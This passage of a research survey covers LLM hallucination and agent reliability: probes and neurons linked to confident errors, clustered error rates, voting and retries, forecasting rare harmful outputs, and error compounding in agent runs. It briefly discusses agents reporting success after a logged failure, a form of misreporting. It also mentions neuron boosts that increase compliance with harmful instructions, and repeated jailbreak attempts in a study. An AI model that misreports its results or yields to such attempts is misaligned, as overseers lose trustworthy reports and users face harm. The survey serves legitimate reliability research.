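When the prompt asked Qwen to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the model's internal directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed. Their similarity, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), fell as low as −0.63, whereas it reached 0.26 when Qwen only rated its confidence. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" also combines the two tasks. If larger models behave the same way, they may compare the 90% threshold with a poor signal of accuracy,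 and asking for the rating in a separate prompt would be safer.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

If a few neurons produced confident errors, developers could watch them or switch them off. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell right from wrong answers to TriviaQA questions in six models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using as few neurons as possible. The probe needed fewer than one in a thousand. In the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, it correctly classified 83% of TriviaQA answers, 74% of answers to biomedical questions and 97% of answers about invented things. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, its accuracy on invented things was only 43%, worse than the 51% for randomly chosen neurons.

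The researchers then turned the neurons' activity up or down. When they turned it up, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, adopt misleading information from the prompt, give up right answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. This is causal evidence that the neurons contribute to excessive compliance, which may be one reason models answer questions they should reject. These tests did not measure whether turning the neurons down makes ordinary factual answers more accurate.

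*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Switching off the nine neurons found in Gemma with TriviaQA lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The researchers count the difference as support for a causal role, but it is small, and a remedy would have to raise accuracy.

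The probe seems to select only a few of the many neurons that carry the same signal, so switching those few off may leave most of the signal intact. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had activity closely matching that of a neuron the probe had not selected, and no neuron was selected for all three sets.

Probes transfer better between some subjects than others. Cavus and colleagues' TriviaQA probe ranked biomedical answers correctly 87% of the time, but their biomedical probe scored 63% on TriviaQA, where chance is 50%. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) compared six fields, including law and science, in five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On the same scale, scores averaged 78% within a field and 56% in a different one. That comparison is correlational, since the researchers did not switch any neurons off. A developer who trains a detector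 on trivia should therefore test it again on the work the model will do.

Probes may also respond to something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a wrong answer that draws on well-learned associations, like the famous paper attributed to Karpathy, could produce internal states much like those of a right answer. Kim and colleagues found that methods using internal signals were the best at detecting confabulations, but all the methods compared were weak, so even these may be unreliable.

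### From short questions to agent runs

Nearly all of these experiments used short factual questions, and in the abstention study the whole answer was a single digit. Short answers make it easy to decide where to read the activations and which probability to treat as confidence, but an agent's report may contain dozens of claims. If the report begins "All tests passed", the probability of "All" is weak evidence of whether the tests passed, because the same word could begin a true report or a false one.

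The familiarity mechanism may also be of little use here, since a sentence saying that tests passed may contain no unfamiliar name. To look for a more suitable signal, researchers could take a frozen run and change only whether the log records a pass or a failure. They could then train a probe on the activations just before the final report. If the probe could distinguish the two logs even when the model reported success for both, the model would have processed the failure and left it out of its report. Steering along the direction the probe found would then test whether the signal can change what the agent reports.

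## How small error rates add up over many agent runs

Most of the error rates so far are per answer, but an agent may write thousands of answers. In Churilov's tests, 2.2% to 3.4% of each model's answers contained an invented package. If each answer has a 3% chance of containing an error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 answers is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. But real errors often cluster on particular prompts or in particular runs, and how they cluster determines which remedies work.

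### The same average with clustered errors

Suppose 10% of task types fail 30% of the time and the rest never fail. The average error rate is still 3%. Among users who each repeat one task type 50 times, one in ten will now see about 15 errors and the rest will see none. A user who runs 50 tasks of randomly chosen types still has a 78% chance of at least one error. The clustering of errors by task type therefore matters most when an agent repeats the same job.

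Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. About 24% of the runs succeeded. The last column shows what would happen if every run had that same chance of success.

| Result of three runs | Observed | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Mixed | 22.5% | 54.1% |
| All failed | 65.0% | 44.5% |

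These are failed tasks of every kind, not just confident errors, and differences in ability between models explain part of the clustering. But invented facts cluster too. In the reruns by Spracklen and colleagues, an invented package name usually came back either every time or never. Dasu and colleagues found 33 of 270 requests on which at least 16 of the 17 models hallucinated.

An agent that writes down a lesson after each failure may still fail in similar ways. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that did this over 500 tasks and failed 142 of them. For 115 of those failures, at least one later failure had a similar description and diagnosis. However, the tasks may have been so alike that any two failures would look similar, and the comparison has no baseline to test for that.

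### What votes and retries can fix

The table shows how well a majority vote among five samples from one model works when all wrong answers are identical. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can win with only two votes.

| Chance that one sample is wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that all five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
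| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

If every task has a 3% error rate, voting almost eliminates the errors. If 10% of task types fail 30% of the time, voting reduces the average only from 3% to 1.6%. And if the 3% comes from one task type in 30 that fails 90% of the time, voting raises the average slightly, to 3.3%, because it removes the occasional right answer.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a voting scheme that assumes independent errors across random seeds and an error rate below 50%. New seeds give independent samples for a given prompt but don't change its error rate. When a model has learned a wrong package name, that rate may be far above 50%.

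Voting among different models can help with some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B answered with the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama is the larger model, which may explain part of the difference. Voting also can't correct an error that every model makes.

Retrying works if at least one answer is right and a test suite, a registry lookup or a person can identify it. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why retries help less across a mixed set of tasks than on a single task. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.5, ten tries leave about a 0.1% chance of failure.

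Now suppose *p* varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, so its average is still 0.5. The average chance that all *k* tries fail is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(*k* + 1). Ten tries leave 9% of tasks unsolved, and even 100 tries leave 1%. For almost all the unsolved tasks, *p* is close to zero.

More generally, if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the unsolved share falls roughly as *k*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when small models tried mathematics problems and when attackers repeatedly tried to make leading models of the time produce harmful answers. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every harmful prompt eventually worked on it, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the decline.

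### What a clean test can miss

An agent that makes no errors in 300 independent trials could still have an error rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the agent would make about 100 errors in 10,000 runs. The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

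A test that repeats the same prompts is more likely to miss errors than one that varies them over the same number of runs. In the example where 10% of task types fail 30% of the time, a developer might pick ten task types at random and run each 30 times. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is an error-prone type, in which case all 300 runs succeed. If each run used a new random task type, the chance that all 300 succeed would be 0.01%.

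For some harmful outputs, the probabilities of interest are between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible in that range.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than only recording whether the model failed once. They do this either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers. A prompt with a 0.1% probability and one with a probability of one in a billion will both usually pass a single trial, but the first is more worrying.

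The method has three steps:

1. Convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
3. Extend the line to the much larger number of prompts expected in real use.

Suppose the fitted line gives the riskiest prompt in 100 a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line is straight, −ln *p* falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

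In the main tests, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

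They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is especially risky. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use and that the line stays straight beyond the test data. A fit to ten points is also noisy, and the researchers checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They studied dangerous instructions and misaligned choices, not invented facts.

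Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the forecasts did worse. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. This can happen when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the other kinds. A coding agent tested on popular libraries could have the same problem when users ask about obscure ones.

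Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst results become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a median factor of 3.3.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's error rate can also rise during a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured this with a deliberately simple task. Models received a dictionary that gave each word a number, and had to keep a running total as new words arrived. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns, even the best model had made an error in more than half of its runs.

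To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

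Self-conditioning makes later errors more likely, even if it doesn't change the chance of a first error. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step until its first error, and a 10% chance at each step afterwards. Over 50 steps, 61% of runs have no errors, the same as with a constant 1% rate, but the runs with errors contain 3.7 on average instead of 1.3.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not become more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reward training makes models less likely to continue an existing pattern, or that removing old reasoning from the transcript helps a model handle each turn independently. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. It helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and the reasoning models sometimes made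 mistakes while rechecking. Majority voting helped only slightly.

The evidence from realistic tasks is less direct. The researchers read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. These judgments are subjective, and an agent may repeat a failed action for other reasons. In HalluHard, wrong references carry over from one answer to the next, which may be another example of self-conditioning.

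Lee found a similar pattern in tool use. For each task, Lee identified the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. After an agent called a tool outside this group, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the group too. Using an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, and some stages of a task may need several. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 points.

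In Lee's data, successful and failed runs used similar tools for at least the first half of the task. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which examined 95 failed runs, found that the first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. These findings are compatible because an agent can invent a fact early and keep using the usual tools. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Restoring an earlier state of the agent would have been enough to recover only 35 of the 95 runs.

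### Visible and silent failures

An error message gives an agent a better chance to stop this process. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on 24 multi-step tasks and caused one tool failure in each run. Some failures, such as a timeout or a missing tool, produced an error message. In others, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

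The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of cases with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. Kraishan then told two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The share of wrong values they detected barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Agents did not always recover from failures they noticed. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the files, bookings and other data in the same state as a run without a fault. Even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched 59.6% of the time, which is within normal variation, but runs with a missing tool matched only 39.9% of the time. The rate after a wrong value was 60.4%, but this measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so a run could count as recovered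 even if its final report contained a false number.

Reasoning helped with self-conditioning, but here the reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without reasoning, and recovered about as often.

Installing an invented package becomes a silent failure once somebody registers the name. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that makes some silent failures visible by checking tool results for signs of trouble, such as contradictory or outdated values. The program also gives the agent a list of tools it could use to recover. In the tested sample, this list helped more than the program's explanation of what was wrong.

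### Finding the pattern and choosing a remedy

Developers can tell scattered errors from clustered ones by running many prompts several times each. If they run prompts for 100 task types ten times each, a 3% error rate will produce about 30 errors. If the errors are scattered at random, they will affect about 26 task types. If they all come from 10% of task types, each failing 30% of the time, they will affect about ten.

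| Pattern | Example | Remedy that suits it | Remedy that does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | An occasional slip in simple arithmetic | Voting, or retries with a reliable check | Correcting individual prompts |
| Clustered on prompts | An invented package name that returns in every rerun | A registry lookup, a reliable source or a correction for that task type | More samples from the same model |
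| Clustered within a run | A wrong total that makes later totals less accurate | Removing errors from the history, or restarting | Voting on each step |
| Silent tool failure | A plausible but wrong number from a tool | An automatic check of the returned value | A general instruction to check results |

Errors that cluster on particular prompts are the hardest to remove by voting, but they may be the easiest to fix once a developer finds them. In the example with 100 task types, correcting the ten where errors cluster would eliminate every error. If the same errors were spread evenly across all 100 types, correcting ten types would eliminate only a tenth of them.
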